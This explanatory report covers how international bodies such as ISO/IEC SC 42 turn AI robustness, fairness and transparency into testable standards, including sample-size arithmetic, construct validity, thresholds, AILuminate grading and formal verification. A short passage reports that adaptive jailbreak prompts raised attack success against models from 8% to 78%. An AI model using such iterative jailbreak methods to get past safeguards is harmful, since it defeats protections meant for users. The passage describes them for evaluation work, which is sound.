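# Measurable international standards for AI robustness, fairness and transparency

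## What a technical standard is and who writes them for AI

Governments and companies often say that artificial intelligence systems should be robust, fair and transparent, but those words alone give a tester little to measure. Standards bodies have spent several years trying to turn them into written requirements that a laboratory or an auditor can check and that many countries will accept. The documents they publish are called technical standards. A standard's force depends partly on what kind of document it is and partly on whether a law or a contract refers to it.

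A robust system keeps its level of performance when its inputs or surroundings change. A fair system does not treat people worse because of the group they belong to. With a transparent system, the people who use it, inspect it or live with its decisions can get the information they need about it.

Official definitions of robustness, fairness and transparency vary. *International Standards on AI*, from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), lists ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary from 2022, as the core international standard defining bias, robustness and transparency. The US agency NIST has its own list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which includes "explainable" and "fair". *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), includes transparency and robustness among the terms that bodies define differently, and leaves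 open whether the differences will matter much in practice. They probably will for measurement, since two laboratories that start from different definitions of robustness are likely to run different tests.

### Standards, laws, principles and codes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do much of their work on information technology together. Their rules for drafters formally define a standard as a document for common and repeated use that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for some activity or its results (ISO/IEC, 2021). The word "guidelines" is important because it lets a document count as a standard without requiring anything of anyone.

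A standard is not binding in itself, but according to ISO/IEC, legislation or a contract that refers to it can create an obligation to follow it. For example, a regulator can cite a standard in a rule, and a hospital buying diagnostic software can require one in its tender. The EU's AI Act gives standards a weaker legal role. A company that meets certain European standards is legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. Drafters may not put legal or contractual requirements into an ISO standard, and a drafting guide hosted by ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, adds that a standard may not require its users to obey the law.

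A principle is looser than either, because it states an aim without specifying how to achieve it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. According to ICC, its 38 member countries, the European Union and nine other countries adhere to them. A code of conduct or code of practice goes further and describes the behaviour expected of a particular group. In 2023, the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. The EU has another code for providers of general-purpose models, intended for use until formal standards are ready.

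A standard differs from these mostly in procedure. National bodies vote on it, and its drafters follow rules that separate requirements from recommendations. The boundary between them is not sharp, though, because ISO counts codes of practice among the forms an International Standard can take.

### The bodies that write AI standards

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which ISO and IEC run jointly. ANSI provides its secretariat. SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). In December 2020 ISO counted six published SC 42 documents and 22 in preparation. By July 2026 SC 42 had 44 published and 48 under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

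The European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN, the general European standards organisation, and CENELEC, the one for electrical subjects. It considers international standards for adoption in Europe and writes its own, mainly to support EU legislation. According to Portail Qualité, JTC 21 had published 18 documents as of July 2026 and had 35 under development.

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that also publishes standards. ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, works alongside CEN and CENELEC in Europe. ISO lists all three as liaison organisations of SC 42, which means they can comment on drafts and propose new projects but cannot vote.

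NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance, and national bodies did not vote on it. ICC reports that organisations in Canada and Latin America still actively use many of NIST's documents.

### From proposal to publication

AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six broad stages in developing a standard that all standards bodies share, though the details differ between ISO, ITU, IEEE and the British body BSI. The ISO and IEC version matters most here because SC 42 follows it. A single rulebook, which took effect on 5 October 2026, sets out the current procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026).

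A national standards body, among others, can propose a project. The committee's participating members, the countries that have committed to working and voting on its documents, then have 12 weeks to decide, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve it and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them nominate experts to do the work. Those experts then write a working draft, a stage that has no fixed length and ends when they agree on a text.

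The committee draft comes next, and national bodies have eight to 16 weeks to comment on it. Each country forms its view at home. According to BIS, India's standards body, a national "mirror committee" called LITD 30 does this for SC 42's work. SC 42 may circulate several drafts before its chair sends one to the enquiry stage, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise, a final draft goes to a six-week vote. Countries can accept it, reject it for technical reasons or abstain, but they can no longer change the technical content. Publication follows within six weeks of approval.

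One round of each of these ballots and comment periods takes 38 weeks at the default lengths. Writing and answering comments take up the rest of the time, which can be long. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for AI management systems, in October 2020. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* gives its publication date as December 2023, a little over three years later. At the same 2020 meeting, the committee agreed to ballot a proposal on explainability, and that document came out in September 2025. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to ballot a document on statistical methods, part of the robustness series. By mid-2026 it had passed its enquiry vote but was still a draft.

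The new rules are stricter. ISO (2026) told its members that any project that fails to reach the approval stage within 36 months will be cancelled automatically, though International Standards can get one extension of up to 12 months. A project as slow as the explainability one would probably be cancelled. The time laboratories spend trying out a test method against one another does not count towards the limit, which helps anyone who wants a standard built on measurement.

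ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, reached by a process that tries to take everyone's views into account, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. If a group keeps up its opposition, the committee's leaders must hear it and try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but they don't have to succeed, and the opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". The leaders decide whether consensus exists, and those who disagree can appeal.

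At the enquiry and approval stages, a vote rather than judgement decides whether a draft passes. At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. The second condition is often harder to meet. SC 42 had 31 participating members in December 2020. If all of them voted and nobody else did, 21 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but eight against would defeat the draft. No single country can block a standard by itself.

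### "Shall", "should" and "can"

A standard may contain both obligations and advice, which ISO and IEC distinguish by verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, which they define as an objectively verifiable criterion from which no deviation is permitted if a user wants to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable but that a user may decline and still claim conformity. "May" gives permission. "Can" indicates that something is possible, without requiring or recommending it. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature.

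If a standard includes the sentence "The provider shall report the error rate for each age group", an auditor can fail a provider that doesn't report those rates. A provider that reports nothing still conforms if the standard uses "should" instead of "shall". A sentence such as "Error rates can differ between age groups" only provides information.

The type of document determines how much of this language it may contain. An International Standard can contain requirements and must pass the full procedure. A Technical Specification can also contain requirements, but ISO and IEC use it when the subject is still developing or agreement on an International Standard is not yet possible. It needs a two-thirds majority in a single eight-week ballot, and competing specifications on the same subject may coexist. A Technical Report is purely informative and may not contain requirements, recommendations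 or permissions. It needs only a simple majority to be published, so it is the easiest of the three to get through a committee.

SC 42's main documents on robustness, fairness and transparency include all three types. The table gives their status in mid-2026.

| Property | Document | Type | Status | Requirements allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, overview for neural networks | Technical Report | Published | No |
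| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods | International Standard | Published | Yes |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-3, statistical methods | International Standard | Draft | Yes |
| Fairness | ISO/IEC TR 24027, bias in AI systems | Technical Report | Published | No |
| Fairness | ISO/IEC TS 12791, treatment of unwanted bias | Technical Specification | Published 2024 | Yes |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792, taxonomy of information | International Standard | Published 2025 | Yes |
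| Transparency | ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Technical Specification | Published 2025 | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the type permits requirements, which are written with "shall". An International Standard can consist entirely of definitions, or of guidance written with "should". This, along with the number of Technical Reports, is why so many documents that people call AI standards contain no obligations, even for someone who has promised to follow them. Titles in ISO's catalogue for SC 42 give a rough idea of the scale. Of 43 published titles in mid-2026, 19 contain the word "overview", "guidance" or "framework", while five contain "requirements", two of them only because the word is part of the name of a series on software quality. Titles are an imperfect guide, since ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements but is called simply "Management system". When a company says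 that it follows an international AI standard, it therefore helps to know which one and whether it contains any requirements.

### Organisations, processes and products

A requirement in a standard may apply to something other than the AI system itself. A management-system standard applies to an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a company to have policies, responsibilities and a way of handling risk. A process standard covers a particular kind of work, such as the work done across the stages of an AI system's life (ISO/IEC 5338). A product standard sets properties that the finished system must have. A test-method standard sets out how to measure a property but may not say how good the result has to be. The draft ISO/IEC 4213, judging by its title, is about measuring the performance of classification and other AI tasks.

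ISO and IEC tell drafters of standards for goods that they should usually leave out manufacturing requirements in favour of tests on the final product. They accept exceptions such as pressure vessels, where someone may have to inspect the manufacturing process itself. In AI, the most prominent standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ICC calls the cornerstone of the core international AI standards. It sets requirements for an organisation's management system rather than for the final product. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because one management system can cover many different AI products and stay in place as they change.

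But the two kinds of standard are used to check different things. A company could meet every clause of a management-system standard and still sell a hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. An auditor would look at whether the company had procedures for finding and handling such a problem, and whether it followed them. A buyer who wants to know the size of the gap needs a test method, and also needs a threshold to decide whether the result is a pass or a fail.

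## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

A principle such as "AI systems should be robust" does not specify what to measure, how to measure it or which result counts as a failure. Writing a measurable standard mostly means specifying these points in the text, so that testers don't each decide them differently.

A testable requirement has seven parts. It specifies a property and a domain of use, which is the range of inputs and conditions the developer intends the system for. It defines a metric, which is a quantity that testers compute from their results, such as an error rate. It describes the test procedure and its data, sets a threshold for passing, and gives a decision rule for judging uncertain results. It also lists the evidence the tester has to keep. If one part is missing, two laboratories can reach opposite verdicts on the same product without either making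 a mistake.

### Rewriting a vague clause

A draft standard for hospital software might contain the clause "The system shall be sufficiently reliable". "Shall" is the right verb, but nobody can verify "sufficiently". The table builds a testable requirement for a program that reads a photograph of a medicine label and returns the drug's name and dose, adding the seven parts one at a time.

| Part | What the drafters add | What two laboratories could do without it |
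|---|---|---|
| Property | "Reliable" means that the program returns the drug name and dose on the label | One counts crashes, the other checks answers |
| Domain of use | Phone photographs that ward staff take of printed labels in ordinary indoor light | One uses clean scans, the other uses crumpled labels in the dark |
| Metric | The share of photographs with a wrong or missing name or dose | One counts "unreadable" as a failure, the other ignores it |
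| Test procedure and data | The laboratory draws 299 photographs at random from a large pool that the developer has never seen. The program gets one attempt at each, and two pharmacists agree on the right answer | One uses the developer's sample pictures, the other collects its own |
| Threshold | A failure rate below 1% | One accepts 5%, the other insists on 0.1% |
| Decision rule | The program passes only if it makes no errors in the 299 tests | One passes a program with two errors, because 2 in 299 is 0.7%. The other wants 95% confidence |
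| Evidence to keep | Photographs, answers, software version, settings and date | One keeps only its verdict, so nobody can repeat the test |

The metric probably needs the most argument. If refusals don't count as failures, a program that rejects nine photographs in ten could still get a perfect score by reading the rest correctly. But treating "unreadable" as equal to a wrong dose is harsh, because a nurse who sees that message will read the label herself. The drafters might prefer two metrics with a threshold for each. Either choice is defensible, as long as they write it into the text.

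The requirement should define the domain of use just as carefully. A narrow domain makes the test easier to pass, but a buyer then learns little from the result about how the program performs in other conditions. A program that passed on ward photographs might do badly on handwritten labels from a small pharmacy.

With all seven parts in place, the two laboratories would at least be testing the same thing. Whether their results matched would then depend on staff, equipment and data.

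### How many tests are enough

The laboratory needs 299 tests because it wants a program that fails exactly 1% of the time to have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all. Such a program has a 0.99 chance of passing any single random test, and a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests. That chance is 5.004% for 298 tests and 4.95% for 299.

A program that fails 1% of the time or more has less than a one-in-20 chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, which is what 95% confidence means here. The chance that a program that passed is good may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad programs developers submit. The number of tests needed without a failure is about three divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about ten times as many tests, or 2,995.

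If the rule allows one failure, the laboratory has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. Allowing two failures raises it to 628.

The extra tests make a good product less likely to fail through bad luck. A program with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would fail the 299-test version about 26% of the time. With 473 tests and one permitted failure, it would fail only about 8% of the time.

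The laboratory has to choose its version of the test before it starts. Suppose it runs 299 tests, sees one failure, and only then decides to extend the test to 473. A program with a 1% failure rate then has a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5% to about 7.6%. The decision rule should also cover retests. If a developer can keep submitting the same program with a 1% failure rate, and the laboratory draws 299 fresh photographs each time, the program has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

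All of this assumes the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another. Suppose the laboratory saves effort by choosing 30 labels and photographing each one ten times. If success depends entirely on the label, the 300 photographs amount to only 30 tests. A perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

In most real cases, tests are only partly independent. A common approximation is to multiply the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of related tests and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the laboratory needs roughly 840 photographs instead of 299. The same correction applies when testers of a chatbot reword one question ten times.

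### Whether the metric measures the property

Under the clause above, a tenfold error in the dose and a small slip in the drug's name each count as one failure, but a hospital would not consider them equally serious. Larger samples can't fix this, because the problem is the metric.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought a vocabulary for this problem from the social sciences into computing. In this vocabulary, a construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. People have to infer it from things they can observe, which always involves assumptions.

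Their simplest example is height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, taking more measurements brings the average closer to the true height. But on dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their heights, and men exaggerate more often and by more. Averaging thousands of those reports would give a very precise estimate that is too high.

Construct reliability is the degree to which similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach consider test–retest reliability the type most relevant to fairness. It means getting the same result at a later date if what is being measured hasn't changed. They cite a school district's statistical model that gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching had almost certainly not changed that much, so the score was probably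 measuring something else.

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, most of which they illustrate with software that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The software's developers used the future cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need.

- **Face validity** is whether the results look plausible. These probably did, since sick people tend to cost more.
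- **Content validity** is whether the metric covers the whole construct and nothing else. Cost also depends on access to care, so it fell short.
- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other, well-established measures of the same construct. Agreement with another measure that shares the same flaw proves little.
- **Discriminant validity** is the absence of unexpected links to other things. Only 18% of the patients whom one such model selected were Black, which was surprising given the health gap between Black and white Americans.
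- **Predictive validity** is whether the metric predicts related facts that went unused in building it. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs turned out to differ in health.
- **Hypothesis validity** is whether the results support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct.
- **Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people act on the results. Here, Black patients lost access to care that they needed.

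Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. That is awkward for a standard, because an assessment against it has to end in a pass or a fail. The drafters can't prove that their metric is valid, but they can publish their reasons for choosing it and the evidence against it. Publishing these matters most for fairness, because choosing between fairness metrics is partly a choice between values.

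Some of the seven aspects can be assessed by calculation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of several benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for mathematical reasoning. If they all measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together across models. The scores should also be distinguishable from scores for other abilities. Otherwise, the benchmarks may be measuring only a model's general capability.

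*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on how well AI researchers do any of this. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts answered 21 questions about each one.

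Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% used random sampling, on which the calculation of 299 tests depends. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. A standard that adopted a popular benchmark unchanged would therefore quite likely contain a disputed definition and a score without a margin of error.

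The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it covered language models, not other systems such as hiring tools. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That agreement is only moderate, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the gap between 16% and anything a testing laboratory would accept is too large for the reviewers' disagreement to explain.

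### Three ways of setting a threshold

A testable requirement needs a passing threshold as well as a valid metric. Drafters can write a fixed number into the standard, let each developer declare and justify a number, or require a comparison with reference systems.

A fixed number is the easiest for a buyer to use, because every product that conforms has met the same threshold and nobody has to read the developer's file to find it. But the committee must agree on a number that suits every use within the standard's scope, which is hard unless the scope is narrow. A one percent error rate might be tolerable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it is alarming for one that reads doses.

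A threshold that the developer sets can fit the product much better than one fixed in the standard, because the developer knows who will use the system and the consequences of an error. But the developer also benefits from a lenient threshold, and it can always pass if it chooses one after seeing the results. Two label-reading systems could both conform to the same standard, one with a failure rate of 0.1% and the other with 5%. This approach probably works only if the developer has to declare the threshold before testing, explain it in terms of harm, and publish it.

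Comparing a system with a reference system avoids having to choose an absolute threshold. The best-developed example is AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy violations. It was built by MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks. A group of specially trained language models judges each response, and the chatbot's score is the percentage of responses that violate the rules. That score divided by the reference system's score determines every grade except the highest (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

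| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | *S\** is at most 0.5 |
| Good | *S\** is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | *S\** is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | *S\** is 3 or more |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems get Good or better. It also makes the requirement stricter as accessible systems improve. If the reference score is 2%, a chatbot with violations in 1.8% of its responses is Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the same chatbot becomes Fair, even though it hasn't changed.

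MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems, all from 2024. Four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none got Excellent. The French list is shorter, and MLCommons names three systems that it left out because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. Google's Gemma 2 9b got Very Good in English and Good in French, while a version of Mistral Large with output moderation got Good in English and Very Good in French. Because the grades are relative, we can't tell from them whether either system is safer in one language than in the other.

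In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed v1.0 of the safety test, along with a draft v0.5 of a separate test for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. By then, MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models across the AILuminate family of tests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains sparse".

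Measured against the seven-part list, AILuminate's weakest part is its decision rule. The grade depends only on the measured score, although Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the range of error around a score can span several grades. The largest source of error they observed was the automated judge. MLCommons tuned it to avoid labeling unsafe responses as safe, so it often labels safe responses as unsafe.

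This is a systematic error, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, treats as a problem of validity. Random errors affect reliability instead. Comparing a system with the reference cancels part of the judge's systematic error, because the judge is too strict with both. The error does not cancel for the Excellent grade, which depends on an absolute number. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, so a chatbot can produce 12 violating responses and still be graded Excellent. A rule requiring 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% would allow only six, even if the prompts were independent and the judge were perfect.

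The domain of use is narrow too. Version 1.0 tests single exchanges with ordinary or moderately knowledgeable users, and it doesn't cover bias. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval used software that kept adjusting its prompts to get past a model's defences. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons warns on the French results page that its tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a problem but can't establish that a system is safe.

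### What the ISO and IEC guidance on evaluation contains

SC 42 has mostly avoided setting thresholds itself. It starts from ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard that extends an older quality model for software in general. A quality model is an organised list of characteristics for judging a system. Some of the characteristics in ISO/IEC 25059 concern the AI product itself, such as functional suitability, usability, reliability and security. The rest concern what happens when people use it, such as whether they are satisfied and whether it exposes anyone to risk.

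TS 25058, a 2024 Technical Specification, gives guidance on evaluating each item. It covers robustness under reliability, and transparency under both usability and user satisfaction. Fairness has no heading of its own, but the advice on correctness includes testing a model on known groups of people to detect bias.

ISO/IEC (2024) explained in the introduction that the document "does not state exact measurements and thresholds" because these vary with the nature of each system. The advice on robustness is sensible but limited. Developers should define the normal operating conditions by clear attributes, test across that range, look for breaking points, and then decide whether the system is robust enough. The advice on transparency is looser, recommending for example that information for stakeholders should be "open, comprehensive and understandable". These clauses all use "should", so none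 binds developers. ISO has since marked the document for revision.

In July 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) published TR 42106, a Technical Report on "differentiated benchmarking", which means holding AI systems to different target values depending on how complex they are and how people use them. The introduction gives the example of estimating someone's disposable income. An advertiser might do this with a simple model to choose which adverts to show, while a bank might use a large neural network to decide on a home loan, where the same error rate would matter far more.

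The final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in December 2025, lists common metrics for tasks such as classification, forecasting and summarisation. Its drafters found that existing metrics mainly cover functional suitability (roughly, whether a system does its task correctly). Measures of reliability, maintainability, usability and security seemed to be missing.

A metric can be sound in general but unsuitable for a particular use. Developers often score object detection by averaging precision over all classes of object. For a driverless car, that average can be high even if the system is poor at recognising pedestrians, because it gives no extra weight to the class that matters most. Developers also often score hospital models that flag patients on their performance across all patients. Doctors may only have time to act on the first few names on the list, so accuracy at the top of the list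 is a more useful measure.

Part of the difficulty is specific to AI. TR 42106 gives several reasons, taken from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, including training data that don't represent the setting where people use the system, conditions that drift over time, and cases where nobody knows the right answer. It suggests setting "levels of specification". Each level would list the benchmarks and procedures for systems with a given potential for harm, so that more dangerous systems undergo more demanding tests. As a Technical Report, TR 42106 can only describe such levels, and another standard or a law would have to impose them.

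### Is a standard without a number empty?

Critics of documents like TS 25058 can make a simple argument against them.

1. A requirement has to separate the systems that meet it from the systems that don't.
2. Robustness, fairness and transparency come in degrees, so only a numeric threshold can separate systems that have enough of them from systems that don't.
3. A standard without a threshold therefore lets through systems of any quality.
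4. A standard that lets through systems of any quality is of no use to a buyer or a regulator.

If all four hold, such a standard is empty, however long it is.

Premise 1 follows fairly directly from the ISO and IEC definition of a requirement. Premise 2 is right about failure rates but too strong for transparency, because some transparency questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a provider publishes its error rate for each age group.

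Premise 4 is the most doubtful. A standard could specify the metric and the test procedure and require every developer to publish the result, without setting a threshold. A very poor system would conform, but its buyers would know it was poor. A hospital could then write its own limit into the contract, and a regulator could set one in a rule. So the argument supports a more modest conclusion, that somebody has to choose a number before any system can pass or fail. It is still a strong objection to guidance with no fixed metric, no threshold and no duty to report.

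Defenders of process requirements go further and argue that numbers often do harm. They would rather require a developer to identify risks, choose suitable tests, justify its own limits and keep records. One reason is that uses vary, so a single threshold for income estimates would be too strict for the advertiser or too lax for the bank. This is a good objection to setting one number for all AI, but it is a weak objection to numbers in general because committees can write narrow standards, such as one for label readers and another for loan decisions, though this takes more work.

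The slow pace of standards work is another reason. SC 42 took more than three years to produce ISO/IEC 42001, and a threshold based on what was achievable at the start could be far too easy by the end. AILuminate's moving reference is one way to address this. Thresholds based on harm should go out of date much more slowly than thresholds based on the state of the art. If a hospital can tolerate a wrong dose in one case in 10,000 because of what a wrong dose does to a patient, better technology doesn't make that figure out of date.

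The hardest objection to answer is that developers will optimise for the test. When permission to sell a product depends on a score, they have every reason to improve the score in whatever way is easiest. Jacobs and Wallach describe how scoring teachers by their pupils' results encouraged them to "teach to the test" and led some schools to manipulate their scores.

Language models can also get inflated test scores unintentionally, because test questions end up in their training data. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did markedly worse on new, similar questions, which suggests that they had already seen some of the originals or close copies. Repeatedly trying to improve on a well-known benchmark also inflates scores, even without leaked questions, because developers keep the techniques that happen to suit it.

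Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder to tune a system to them. MLCommons therefore publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test. It also reserves the right to exclude developers who raise their scores without making their systems correspondingly safer. But hidden prompts become less useful as laboratories reuse them, and replacing them costs money. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with a public standard, whose users expect to see exactly what it requires. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method for collecting test data and keep each batch secret until after it is used.

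Companies can game process requirements too, for example by showing auditors tidy records of risk meetings that changed nothing. These requirements also assume that companies with good procedures build systems that fail less often. That may well be true, but it is a claim about construct validity, and checking it would mean measuring how often the systems fail.

The case for a fixed threshold seems strong for a narrow use in which failures are easy to recognise, such as reading a label. It is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list the situations in which people will use one, let alone sample from them at random. A standard for chatbots could still fix the metrics for some known hazards and require the developer to declare its limits before testing and publish the results. Others could then see whether the developer had set itself an easy target.

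## Measuring robustness

Robustness means keeping performance when conditions change, so a tester has to measure performance at least twice, under normal conditions and under changed ones. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to do this for neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training it on examples. Most modern chatbots, image classifiers and speech recognisers are neural networks.

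ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the first part of the series, defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No test could cover every circumstance, and no system could meet the definition, since even a perfect speech recogniser fails if someone unplugs the microphone. Testers therefore have to choose which changes in circumstances to test. The report warns that a goal such as "robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague, because the same network could meet it completely or not at all, depending on which inputs are used.

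A robust system isn't necessarily a good one. A speech recogniser that gets 60% of commands right in a quiet room and 59% in a noisy one loses almost no accuracy to noise, but it makes too many mistakes to be useful. A standard that requires robustness therefore also needs to require accuracy under normal conditions.

### Inside the domain, outside it and under attack

The draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC (2025), explains the main distinctions using the example of a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany.

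In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions that can occur within the intended domain of use, such as background speech, a cheap microphone or a damaged audio file. Rare words also count, such as English technical terms that have become part of everyday German.

Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs that typically come from outside the domain, such as Austrian German, which has some words and pronunciations of its own. The developer never promised that the system would work for Austrians, but a buyer may still want to know what happens when an Austrian uses it. ISO/IEC also counts familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions as out-of-distribution. Suppose the recogniser is 90% accurate for men and 96% for women. If the developer expected equal numbers of each, the expected overall accuracy is 93%. In a workplace where 80% of the speakers are men, it falls to 91.2%, although the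 accuracy for men and for women has not changed.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand small input changes designed to cause mistakes. The draft counts it as in-domain, presumably because the changes are slight, but it needs a separate test because an attacker searches for the worst case, which random noise does not do. The draft suggests measuring the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when an attack can change each one by up to a fixed amount. The result depends on the attack as well as the network, so a weak attack can make a fragile system look robust.

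The line between in-domain and out-of-distribution depends on how the developer describes the domain. A developer whose system fails on background speech could restrict the domain to quiet rooms, which would make the failure out-of-distribution. ISO/IEC guards against this mainly by requiring the organisation to define and document the domain and to state which kind of robustness it is testing. The description can be specific. In an example from the second part of the series, the domain of a face detection system might require faces to be at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible.

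### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

Part 1, the 2021 overview, sorts the methods into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets and compare it with a threshold. Formal methods prove that a mathematical property holds across a range of inputs. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, so another tester can't always reproduce the results. According to ISO/IEC, each family gives only a partial view of robustness, and testers usually need to combine them.

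The overview also describes a workflow in which the tester states the goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, the tester returns to an earlier step and may modify the metrics. Changing the metrics is reasonable during development but would be dangerous in a final assessment, because a developer could keep changing them until the system passed.

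Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full International Standard on formal methods. Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is a draft dated 8 December 2025. The enquiry vote closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO/IEC still listed Part 3 as under development in June, so its requirements could change before publication.

### Proving that an output cannot change

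The simplest formal property to state is stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it for a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of several classes. In simplified notation, a classifier *f* is stable around an input *x* if

for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

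Here ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest distance the tester wants to cover. For a photograph, the distance is often the largest change in any single pixel value. With ε = 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the property covers every image made by changing each pixel value by at most 2.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 such values. Each can take up to five settings, so there can be up to 5³⁰⁷² images to check, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, and a random sample could easily miss the few that change the answer, but a proof covers every image.

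A common way to find a proof is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, computes the score 2*a* − *b*, and answers "car" if the score is positive. With ε = 0.1, *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5. The score then lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so it stays positive and the answer can't change. With ε = 0.3, the score could be as low as −0.1, and the input *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.7 is a counterexample.

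In a network with many layers, the ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two parts of a network both compute *a*, and the final score is the first minus the second plus 0.15. The true score is always 0.15. But a program that uses only the range of each part, 0.5 to 0.7, calculates a lowest possible score of −0.05, so it can't prove that the score is always positive. If it splits the range and checks 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7 separately, the lowest possible score in each half is 0.05, which proves it. Large networks can need an enormous number of splits.

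A program that does this, called a verifier, can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. The range method without splitting is sound but incomplete.

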